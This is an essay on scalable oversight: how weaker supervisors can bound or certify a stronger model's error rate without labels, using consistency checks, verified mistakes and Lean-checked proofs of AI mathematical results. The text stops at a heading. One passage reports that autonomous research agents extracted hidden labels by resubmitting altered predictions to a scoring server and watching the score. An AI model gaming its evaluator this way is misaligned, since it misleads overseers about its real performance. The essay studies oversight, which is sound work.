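# Showing that a student model is wrong and showing that it is better than its supervisor, without labels

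## Students, supervisors and testing without labels

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples with answers attached, such as "spam" for an e-mail, "benign" for a scan, or the best move for a chess position. Training adjusts the model until its answers resemble the ones supplied. Developers then measure how often the model is right by comparing its answers on new examples with the answers supplied for those. Both steps depend on the supplier knowing the right answers. If the supplier knows less than the model could learn, the model trains on faulty answers, and even if the training works, nobody has an answer key to confirm it.

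A woman who gathers mushrooms as a hobby sorts 1,000 photographs of them into edible and poisonous, mostly correctly. Her nephew has sharper eyes and has read every field guide in the library, but he has never sorted mushrooms, so he learns from her two piles. He may become better at it than she is, because her mistakes conflict with what he has read and he works out what she was trying to do. Or he may also learn her mistakes, such as judging any mushroom with a white cap to be edible. Someone must then decide whose sorting the family should trust when choosing what to eat, with no mycologist nearby to ask.

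The aunt is the supervisor, the weaker person, group or model that trains or oversees the student. The nephew is the student, the model whose answers people may or may not have reason to trust. "Label" on its own means the true answer to an item, while "the supervisor's labels" are the supervisor's answers, which can be wrong. Every photograph has a label, because the mushroom in it is either poisonous or not. "Without labels" means that nobody involved has a trusted copy of the true answers.

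### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this predicament into an experiment at OpenAI, with a small language model in the aunt's place and a large one in the nephew's. They first fine-tuned the small model (trained it further, on one task) on true labels, which made it the supervisor. The supervisor then answered fresh items, and they fine-tuned the large model on those answers, which made it the student. Finally they fine-tuned the same large model on true labels, to see how well it could do with good teaching. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered or PGR, compares the three accuracies:

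PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor scores 60%, its student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing of model sizes. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its confidence in its own answers where they differed from the supervisor's. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40%. In reward modelling, which involves predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

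Burns and colleagues used true labels to show that the student was better than its supervisor. The student is better if the numerator of that fraction is positive, and both numbers in the numerator come from marking answers against true labels. In the mushroom case, this would mean having a mycologist mark both piles, even though the nephew worked without one. Burns and colleagues also used true labels to make the supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to mark students repeatedly while improving their methods (they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of this repeated marking). They acknowledge in a footnote that no such labels will exist for tasks beyond human evaluation, and say that the experiment allows them for scientific purposes.

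Burns and colleagues measured how much the lack of labels hurts one decision, when to stop training. A student much larger than its supervisor often improves at first and then begins to copy the supervisor's errors, so stopping early helps. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to true labels gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping according to the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues call this use of true labels cheating and rightly say that it is not a valid method. A real overseer would not have those labels, and so would lose the 10 points and could not detect the loss.

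An overseer could instead argue by analogy that students have beaten their supervisors in the laboratory, so this one probably does too. The argument has some force, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Their large models were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, which may make human-level ability unusually easy to bring out. Small models' errors may also be harder for a student to imitate than human errors will be for a system that has learned in detail how humans think.

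Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same three steps and the same formula, and again trains the ceiling model on true labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working as autonomous research agents. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. The researchers had removed every label from the agents' workspace, but a remote server still used the labels to score each set of predictions, which gave the agents indirect access to them. Some agents recovered labels by changing one answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR went up.

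Finding where the new methods stopped working also required labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and that a trial on the company's own Claude Sonnet 4 produced no statistically significant improvement. An overseer who knew only the 0.97 score would have expected better results.

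Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, get closer still to the ceiling by discarding the supervisor's doubtful answers before the student sees them. Their supervisor averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest student reached 87.1% when trained on the filtered answers and 87.0% when trained on true labels. That student had scored 79.4% before any of this training, so it already led its supervisor by almost 27 points, but measuring that lead required labels. The filter also needs labels of its own. It is a small network trained on a labelled dataset of the same format to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether an answer is right, and it works less well when the task format changes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that labels are often plentiful for well-studied tasks and scarce only for the target task. That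 defence is fair for many purposes, but it helps less when graders can't judge the answers anywhere in the field.

### Error rates and one-sided evidence

A model's error rate on a set of items is the number it gets wrong divided by the number of items. If the aunt misplaces 200 of her 1,000 photographs, her error rate is 20%. A student has superiority on a set of items when its error rate on them is lower than the supervisor's. The nephew might make fewer errors than his aunt on the common species that fill her albums but more on rare ones. An error rate also counts all mistakes equally, whether throwing out a good chanterelle or cooking a death cap, so a student with a lower error rate is not necessarily safer to rely on.

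Without labels, we can't count a model's errors directly, but we can look for answers that cannot all be right. A consistency check takes a rule that the true answers to related questions must obey and applies it to the model's answers. A violation is a group of answers that breaks the rule. For example, two photographs of the same mushroom, from above and from the side, belong in the same pile. If the nephew puts them in different piles, at least one of his answers is wrong, and his aunt can know this without knowing which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing highly capable models in this way. One of its examples is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Whether or not that number is right, the forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group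 stage.

Sometimes the supervisor can also catch a student's mistake directly. For example, the nephew, who is the student, labels a photograph of a mushroom as edible. The aunt, who is his supervisor, looks again and sees the sac at the base of the stem that identifies a death cap. She might have missed the sac when sorting the photographs herself, but once she has seen it, she can be sure his label is wrong.

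Violations and verified mistakes can expose errors but cannot confirm that answers are correct. When the nephew puts both photographs in the same pile, he may have sorted both correctly or both incorrectly. Fluri and colleagues accept this limitation. They mainly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, even though they find fewer errors this way. They also note that a single counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, while for most rules it is hard to prove that a model is consistent on every possible input.

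### Four claims that are easy to run together

Finding one mushroom on which her nephew contradicts himself doesn't show the aunt that his sorting is no good, nor does finding none in a week of searching show that she should hand him the basket. It helps to separate four claims she might be making.

1. *The student is wrong somewhere.* One violation proves it, and so does one verified mistake.
2. *The student's error rate exceeds some figure.* This takes more findings, and they must not overlap. Fifty contradictory pairs with no photograph in common contain at least fifty errors, so the nephew's error rate on the 1,000 photographs is at least 5%, and certainly above 4%.
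3. *The student is worse than the supervisor.* This is a comparison, and a floor under the nephew's errors does not settle it alone. An error rate of 5% is poor if the aunt's is 2% and splendid if hers is 20%, and without labels her rate is as unknown as his.
4. *The student is better than the supervisor.* This is superiority. It needs, in some form, a limit on how many errors the nephew makes compared with his aunt, whereas a violation only ever adds to the errors known to be his.

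If the nephew gets 50 photographs wrong and the aunt gets 200 wrong, he is wrong somewhere and his error rate exceeds 4%, but he is still better than she is. Real systems behave like this too. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far above human level, yet Fluri and colleagues found that it gave different evaluations to positions that are equivalent under the rules. They conclude that such models "cannot be trusted for correctness", which is reasonable if trust means relying on every single answer, but is not a reason for a weaker player to overrule the engine.

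I think it is more dangerous to conclude that a student is better than its supervisor after failing to show that it is worse, if only because that conclusion is more comfortable. The student may still be worse, and even a proof that it isn't would leave open that the two are equally good.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced by a model it had not released, on 372 problems or groups of problems. Within 24 hours it withdrew three of them for errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 others. The withdrawals prove that the model made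 errors, and that at least 3 of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, had serious faults when first published. Nobody yet knows how much higher the true share is. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

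Mathematics is a favorable case because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, and a proof that passes establishes the statement as written in Lean. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), only 127 of the solved problems came with such code, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the release contains. Legal judgments and long-range forecasts have no equivalent of Lean. Burns and colleagues imagined a future assistant writing a million lines of complicated code. Tests could show that such a program fails, but people would still have to judge whether it does what the user meant.

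The thesis to test is that checks can show that a student is wrong, but that no number of passed checks shows by itself that the student is better than its supervisor. Violations and verified mistakes can show that a student is wrong somewhere and that its error rate exceeds some figure. Given enough knowledge of the supervisor, they may also show that the student is worse. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives one reason to take the thesis seriously. It proves, for a simple class of learners, that two worlds can have identical unlabelled data even though the student beats its supervisor in only one of them.

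The thesis might fail in two ways. First, some theorems do guarantee, without labels, that a student is better than its supervisor, but they rely on assumptions about where the truth can lie or how several judges err. Much then depends on whether an overseer could ever know that those assumptions hold. Second, if a bad student would usually fail a check and a good one would usually pass it, a pass should be some evidence that the student is good, even if it falls well short of proof. An overseer would want to know how strong that evidence is.

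## What a contradiction in a student's answers proves

The aunt can catch her nephew in a contradiction because she knows that two photographs show the same mushroom, and so must have the same true answer. Fluri and colleagues put this reasoning in a general form, with one relation, P, among the questions and another, Q, among the answers:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds

The x's are questions and the y's are their true answers. For the photographs, P is "these show the same mushroom" and Q is "these answers are the same". The overseer picks questions for which P holds, collects the student's answers, and checks whether they satisfy Q, which doesn't require knowing any of the y's. If the answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong, because the true answers would.

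In the World Cup example, P is the fact that Argentina can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, and Q is the requirement that winning be no more probable than surviving. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% for winning and 40% for surviving. We can't tell whether the first forecast is too high, the second is too low, or both. But the true probability of winning is at most that of surviving, so the errors in the two forecasts must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

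The "true answer" to a forecasting question can mean either the outcome or the probability an accurate model of the world would give. Argentina either wins or doesn't, so a forecast of 50% always misses the outcome by half. It is therefore more useful to call a forecast wrong when it differs from the accurate model's probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, require their rules to hold in both senses, for every possible outcome and for every correct forecast.

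Many rules fit this pattern. If a chess position allows only one legal move, playing it should not change anyone's chances of winning. The number of people who have climbed Everest can't go down from one year to the next. A judge who refuses bail to a suspect shouldn't grant it to the same suspect with an extra crime on his record. Software engineers have used such rules since 1998 in what they call metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 of them for language tasks alone.

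### From violations to a number of errors

Counting one error for each contradictory pair works only as long as no two pairs share a photograph. Suppose the nephew calls nine photographs of one mushroom edible and a tenth poisonous. The tenth clashes with each of the others, which makes nine violations, but a single mistake may account for all of them. (He may also have made nine mistakes, if the tenth photograph is the one he got right.)

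An overseer can safely count a set of violations that share no answers, but this can undercount the student's errors. Suppose a student answers yes when asked whether Argentina will win the next World Cup, and also answers yes for Brazil and for France. Only one team can win, so any two of these answers contradict each other. Any two of these contradictions share an answer, so the overseer can count only one, even though at least two of the answers must be wrong.

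To get the exact minimum, the overseer works out how few answers would have to change before the whole set obeyed the rules. A permitted labelling is an assignment of true answers that breaks none of the known rules, or in other words a possible answer key. The real answer key is one of these, whichever it is. So the student's errors must number at least as many as the answers that separate it from the nearest permitted labelling:

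number of errors ≥ fewest changes that turn the student's answers into a permitted labelling

The rules alone can't prove a higher minimum number of errors, because the permitted labelling closest to the student's answers might be the true one. In the World Cup example, the minimum is two. The student has exactly two errors if one of its three teams wins, and three if Spain wins instead.

Database researchers face the same problem with tables that contradict themselves. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses a table of five American airports, four of them in Key West. Airports in the same town must have the same country and continent, and airports in the same country must have the same continent. One version of the table has four wrong entries, such as "USA" for "US" or "Am" for "NAm". Seven pairs of rows then clash, so the raw count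 of violations overstates the number of wrong entries. At most two of those pairs can be chosen without sharing a row, so counting non-overlapping violations gives a lower bound of two. The true minimum number of changes needed to remove every clash is three, because all four Key West rows clash with one another and at most one of them can stay as it is. Three changes are enough if one of them moves an airport to a different town, but the repaired table is then false even though it satisfies every rule.

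The minimum is a valid lower bound on the number of errors, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Computing Optimal Repairs for Functional Dependencies* (Livshits, Kimelfeld and Roy, 2017) gives an example in which a company's headquarters is listed in both Paris and Madrid, and different repairs keep different cities. The paper also suggests using the size of the smallest repair as an "educated estimate" of how many errors the data contains. Unlike the lower bound, this estimate assumes that most errors show up as violations, which nobody can check without labels. For some sets of rules, finding the smallest repair is also NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every large case. An overseer who can't compute it can still count non-overlapping violations to get a valid, if lower, bound.

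Adding rules leaves fewer permitted labellings, so the floor can rise but never fall. If only one labelling remains, the floor equals the student's actual number of errors. A label is a very strict rule, such as "the answer to question 12 is yes". *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) writes labelled examples as rules of this kind and shows that, if there are no other rules, the share of violated rules is the ordinary error rate. Without labels, many permitted labellings usually remain, and some may differ greatly from the student's answers.

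### Yes/no questions and their negations

Yes/no questions that come in opposite pairs make it easiest to see how far a student's answers can be from the truth. For instance, Fluri and colleagues ask whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and separately whether half or fewer will be. The correct answer to exactly one of these questions is yes.

If a student answers yes to both or no to both, it violates the rule and exactly one of its answers is right. If it answers yes to one and no to the other, it obeys the rule, and its answers are either both right or both wrong.

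Suppose there are n pairs, so 2n questions, and the student violates a share v of the pairs. The violated pairs contribute vn errors. If the student is wrong on both questions in k of the consistent pairs, those contribute another 2k. So

error rate = (vn + 2k) / 2n = v/2 + k/n

The overseer knows v but not k, which can be anything from 0 to the number of consistent pairs, (1 − v)n. Putting in those two extremes gives

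v/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − v/2

| Share of pairs violated | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The interval is widest for a student that never contradicts itself, because it may be right about everything or wrong about everything. A student that says yes to everything violates every pair, and we know that exactly half its answers are wrong because each pair holds one right answer and one wrong one. It would be very strange in practice for a student to be wrong about everything, but consistent error is common. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that 60% of the wrong answers that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave to finance questions were highly consistent across reworded versions.

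The interval covers all 2n questions, negations included. An overseer who cares only about the original questions learns less, because the student could violate every pair by getting only the negations wrong. If the overseer instead tosses a coin for each pair to decide which question counts, each violated pair has an even chance of contributing its error, so the expected error rate is again at least v/2.

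A third possible answer weakens the result further. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) deals with puzzles in which a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. Negating the statement swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. If a student calls both a statement and its negation true, and the premises settle neither, both answers are wrong. A violated pair can therefore contain one error or two, so the highest possible error rate is 100% whatever v is. A student can also pass every negation check by always answering "unknown", even when the premises settle the matter.

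### Comparing the student with the supervisor

If a supervisor and a student answer the same 100 pairs of plain yes/no questions, the supervisor might contradict itself on 40 pairs and the student on 5. The supervisor's error rate would then be between 20% and 80%, and the student's between 2.5% and 97.5%.

The student may well be better than its supervisor, but having fewer contradictions doesn't prove it. If both are right wherever they are consistent, the supervisor has 40 errors in 200 answers and the student has 5. But if the student is wrong on just 18 of its 95 consistent pairs, it has 41 errors, more than the supervisor. A few mistaken beliefs that persist when questions are reworded would be enough to cause this. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but they needed to know the outcomes to establish this.

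More pairs would not help. The lowest possible error rate, v/2, is never above 50%, and the highest, 1 − v/2, is never below it. Every interval from negation pairs therefore contains 50%, and any two such intervals overlap. Two violation rates by themselves can't show that the student is better than the supervisor, and they can't show that it is worse, even with a million pairs. (The overseer can narrow the possibilities by also comparing the two sets of answers question by question, since where they disagree only one can be right.)

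The student's five violations show that its error rate on these 200 questions is at least 2.5%, which refutes any claim that it answers them perfectly or with 99% accuracy. Refuting the claim that the student is better than its supervisor also requires an upper bound on the supervisor's error rate, which has to come from another source. For example, a student that violates 20% of its pairs gets at least 10% of the answers wrong. If the supervisor took a similar test last year and an expert marked 8% of its answers wrong, the student is worse, provided that the supervisor does no worse on this year's questions. The old labels can't confirm that condition.

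The student's five violations would prove that it is no better than the supervisor only if the supervisor's error rate were 2.5% or less. This supervisor contradicts itself on 40 pairs, so its error rate is at least 20%, and the student could still be better. The violations don't prove that it is, because we have no useful upper bound on the student's error rate.

### Rules that hold only approximately

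These bounds depend on rules without exceptions, which Fluri and colleagues call "hard" constraints, and on questions that really stand in the relation P. Cho and colleagues give x² = (−x)² as an example. If a program returns different squares for 7 and −7, the program is at fault. They describe rules about language as closer to guidelines, because people can carry out an instruction such as "replace a word with a synonym" in many ways, some of which change the meaning. Swapping "tallest" for "highest" in a question about buildings is harmless, but a film review that says "superb" instead of "great" may rightly get a higher score from a model.

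Two wordings of the same question must have the same true answer, but it can be difficult to make sure that a paraphrase asks the same question. One of Fluri and colleagues' pairs asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of exports will drop below half "by 2035" and then whether it will do so "before 2035". If that happened in mid-2035, a careful reader might answer yes to the first and no to the second. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but concede that some unsound ones may remain.

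Negations can go wrong in the same way. "Will more than half of the Senate be women?" and "Will fewer than half be women?" are not exact opposites, because the answer to both is no if exactly 50 of the 100 senators are women. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write their related questions, then used another model call to discard sets that did not fit, such as a supposed negation whose detailed terms did not negate the original. This presumably removes many bad pairs, but the proof still depends partly on a model's judgment.

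Some questions also have more than one right answer. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time. A rule that the answers must match would count this as a violation, although both are correct. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and rule, so 60% is not the rate among all the violations they found. As a rough guide, fifty non-overlapping violations of such rules would suggest about thirty errors, whereas fifty non-overlapping violations of a hard rule would prove fifty.

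With numerical answers, the overseer must also decide how large a contradiction has to be to count. In chess, playing an engine's recommended move should leave its evaluation of the position almost unchanged, but a tiny shift is not a mistake, because the game is one move closer to its end and slightly less uncertain. A forecaster that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next is strictly inconsistent, since at least one figure must be off by a point or more, but Paleka and colleagues see no reason to discard a forecaster over so small a gap. They count answers to a question and its negation as inconsistent only when the violation is roughly as large as giving one 50% and the other 60%, or larger.

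One way to measure the size of a contradiction is by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. Forecasts for an event and its negation should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points, and so do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the second pair is more than five times as bad by this measure. The 89% forecast implies that the negation has an 11% chance, while the other forecast gives it 1%, and a bettor can make a much larger guaranteed profit from that disagreement than from one between 50% and 60%.

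Small flaws in the rules matter most for good students. Suppose that up to a share a of the negation pairs are faulty, so that the rule doesn't really apply to them, and the overseer can't tell which. In the worst case every faulty pair is among the violations, so only v − a of the pairs are certain to hold exactly one error, and the interval becomes

(v − a)/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − (v − a)/2

If 5% of the pairs are faulty, the supervisor that violates 40% still has an error rate between 17.5% and 82.5%. For the student that violates 5%, the interval is again 0 to 100%, because all of its contradictions might come from badly written questions. Fluri and colleagues expect contradictions to become rarer as models improve. They suggest that testers may then need looser rules to find any, and that people or trustworthy models should vet the results. Without that vetting, testers using looser rules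 would find more apparent errors in a strong student but could prove fewer of them.

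## How disagreements and verified mistakes bear on which of the two is better

We can't tell whether a student is better than its supervisor from their two violation rates, but we can learn more by comparing their answers item by item. Suppose the nephew and his aunt sort the same 1,000 photographs into "edible" and "poisonous" piles, and they agree on 800. On each of those 800, they are either both right or both wrong, so they made the same number of mistakes there. On each of the other 200, exactly one of them is right. Which of them has the lower error rate therefore depends only on the 200 disagreements.

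Call the number of items N, the number of disagreements d, and the number of disagreements on which the student is right w. The supervisor is right on the other d − w. The student's advantage, meaning the supervisor's error rate minus the student's, is

advantage = (w − (d − w)) / N = (2w − d) / N

If the nephew is right on 120 of the 200, his aunt is right on 80, and he is ahead by 40 photographs in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. Without labels, nobody knows how many of the 200 he is right on. His highest possible advantage is 20 points, if he is right on all of them, and his lowest is minus 20, if he is wrong on all of them.

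A student that rarely disagrees with its supervisor can't be much better. If the two agree on 99% of yes/no items, the student's accuracy is at most one percentage point higher, and if they agree on every item, their accuracy is the same.

### Mistakes the supervisor finds in the student's answers

The aunt now goes through the 200 disagreements and finds 30 photographs on which she can see beyond doubt that her nephew is wrong. She was right about each of these, because only one of them could be. At best he is right on the remaining 170, which puts him 140 photographs ahead, so his highest possible advantage falls from 20 points to 14. His lowest stays at minus 20, because he may be wrong about the other 170 as well. If the supervisor verifies m student mistakes among the disagreements, then

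−d/N ≤ advantage ≤ (d − 2m)/N

With 100 verified mistakes, the nephew can at best tie with his aunt, so he can't be better than her. One more mistake would show that he is worse by at least two photographs. But m doesn't appear on the left-hand side, so no number of his mistakes can raise the minimum.

Mistakes that the student and supervisor share don't affect which of them is better, because they count equally against both. If the aunt discovers that both sorters called a death cap edible, she has found a dangerous mistake, but it doesn't help her tell which of them is better at sorting.

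She could conclude from the 30 that her nephew is right about the other 170 only if she could recognise every mistake he made. The 170 contain the photographs on which he knows better than she does, along with any mistakes too subtle for her to see, and she can't tell them apart.

A mycologist could settle 50 of the disagreements, chosen at random. If he sided with the nephew on 35, she could estimate that the nephew is right on about 140 of the 200, an advantage of 8 percentage points in accuracy, give or take about 5. She would need no verdicts on the 800 photographs where she and the nephew agree. But the mycologist's verdicts are labels, which an overseer of a very capable student may be unable to get.

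### Mistakes the supervisor finds in its own answers

To raise the lowest possible advantage, somebody has to show that the student is right on some of the disagreements. With yes/no items, the supervisor can do this by finding its own mistakes. For example, the aunt has called a mushroom edible, and her nephew, who disagrees, tells her to look at the base of the stem. She looks, and finds the sac she had overlooked. If she verifies s mistakes of her own among the disagreements, and m of his, then

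(2s − d)/N ≤ advantage ≤ (d − 2m)/N

Sixty such discoveries raise the minimum from minus 20 points to minus 8. With 101, the minimum becomes positive, and she has proved without a mycologist that her nephew is better than she was. Such an argument, which proves superiority from observations and stated assumptions, is called a certificate. Its main assumption is that she was wrong on all 101. If her nephew talks her out of a correct answer, she raises his score for a mistake he made.

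The certificate also covers only her original sorting. After she corrects her 101 mistakes, they still disagree on 99 photographs, and his advantage over her corrected sorting could be anywhere from minus 9.9 to 9.9 points. To prefer his judgment on next autumn's mushrooms, she must also assume he will do as well on those.

Finding enough of these mistakes is hard because she made them herself. She can see a sac once someone points to it, but she needs a microscope to see a difference in the spores. If that difference is how her nephew knows, their disagreement stays unsettled even though he is right.

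### More than two possible answers

Suppose the aunt and her nephew name the species instead of sorting the photographs into two piles. She calls an orange mushroom a chanterelle and he calls it a false chanterelle, but it is a jack-o'-lantern, so both are wrong. Their agreements still don't affect the comparison, but a verified mistake by one of them no longer shows that the other is right.

Each mistake therefore counts for half as much. Thirty verified mistakes by the nephew remove 30 photographs on which he might have been ahead, so his highest possible advantage falls only to 17 points:

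−(d − s)/N ≤ advantage ≤ (d − m)/N

| Verified mistakes among the 200 disagreements | Possible advantage, two answers | Possible advantage, more than two answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20 to 20 points | −20 to 20 points |
| 30 by the student | −20 to 14 | −20 to 17 |
| 100 by the student | −20 to 0 | −20 to 10 |
| 101 by the student | −20 to −0.2 | −20 to 9.9 |
| 101 by the supervisor | 0.2 to 20 | −9.9 to 20 |
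| 200 by the supervisor | 20 | 0 to 20 |

Even if the aunt finds that she was wrong on all 200 photographs, she hasn't shown that her nephew is better, because he may have been wrong on all of them too. To be sure that he is better, she must confirm that he was right on more photographs than the number on which she might still be right and he wrong.

### Answers that people can check outright

For some tasks, a supervisor who could never have found the right answer can still recognise it. Games are the most familiar example. If the task is to win at chess, the aunt and her nephew can play 100 games and count the wins without either understanding why a particular move was good. But the score only measures how well he plays against her, and doesn't show who is right about every position they disagree on. If she thinks a position is drawn and he thinks White is winning, he could be wrong and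 still win it against her because she missed the best defence.

Computer programs allow a similar comparison. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through 50 towns. The supervisor's program returns a route of 1,940 km, and the student's returns one of 1,900 km. Anyone with a map can confirm that the student's route visits every town and add up the distances. This proves that the supervisor's route isn't the shortest. The student's may not be the shortest either, so both may have failed the task as set, but the company would still save 40 km by using the student's route.

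More generally, testers can run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A correct output proves only that the program handles that input correctly, not that it handles untested ones. The test also depends on how well its author understood what the user wanted. If nobody told the testers that the lorries can't use a certain bridge, both programs may pass with routes that no driver can follow.

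A formal proof covers every case, and a computer can check it. If a model produces such a proof that a conjecture is false, mathematicians who believed the conjecture can verify their mistake, even though none of them could have found the disproof. OpenAI claimed such a result on 26 October 2026, when it announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, people had long assumed the hypothesis to be true. If the disproof holds up, it settles one disagreement in the model's favour.

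Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small piece of code that applies basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how much people now depend on it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read in full. A day later the organisation that develops Lean reported "full confidence" in the proof. The kernel has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

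### What the checks on OpenAI's manuscripts cover

Such checks can leave much of a task uncovered, as they do for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had none. Business Standard reports that OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions, but until it does, people have to check more than half of the results by reading them.

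The choice of problems also affects the comparison. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If mathematicians had failed to solve a problem, a valid proof puts the model ahead of them on that problem, while a failure leaves the two level. But a set of problems that people have already failed to solve can hardly show people ahead, so the results reveal little about how the two would compare on mathematics in general. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the model's failures as well, which OpenAI says number in the thousands.

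A paper's Lean code may prove something other than what the paper claims. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and finds that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who counted each paper with Lean code as a verified success would overestimate the model.

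Suppose that mathematicians and a model give yes/no verdicts on 1,000 conjectures and disagree on 200. Without proofs, the model's accuracy could be as much as 20 percentage points below the mathematicians'. If the model provides Lean proofs for 60 of its disputed verdicts, and all 60 prove the intended statements, its accuracy can be at most 8 points below theirs. If about 13% of the proofs (the same share as 38 in 290) prove something else, eight of them no longer count, and the model's accuracy could be up to 9.6 points below.

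Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, even if nobody reads the proof. Xena's two-line Lean version of Fermat's last theorem shows how easily a statement can go wrong. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more, but the Lean version covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean version is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but will reject every attempt to prove it, so this mistake would eventually be noticed. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

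Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. According to the Xena blog, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library of AI-generated code, and the blogger has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but it gives the supervisor much less certainty than reading a two-line statement would.

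Running the check can also be hard. When Anthropic asked the same blogger to examine its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's last theorem, the blogger's own computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic supplied.

In the autumn of 2026, people disputed whether a formal statement correctly expressed the problem it was meant to capture. OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It convened five physicists, who compared the Lean version with the problem and said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They could judge the statement without understanding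 the proof. But *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the official description of the problem rules out the weak kind of existence that the model proved, unless it comes with further properties. A proof checker can't resolve this dispute, because it is about what the people who set the problem meant.

A formal proof may also leave the written one unverified. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with the accompanying Lean code and found that they don't contain the same proof. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof can settle the item if the question is whether the theorem is true, but it gives no support if the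 question is whether the paper's argument is sound.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem, because the prose can be ambiguous. This is a strong reason not to let a model translate its own paper and then treat a pass as proof that the paper is right. Experts can still agree on what a particular theorem means, and they usually do.

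### Alarms for judges that disagree

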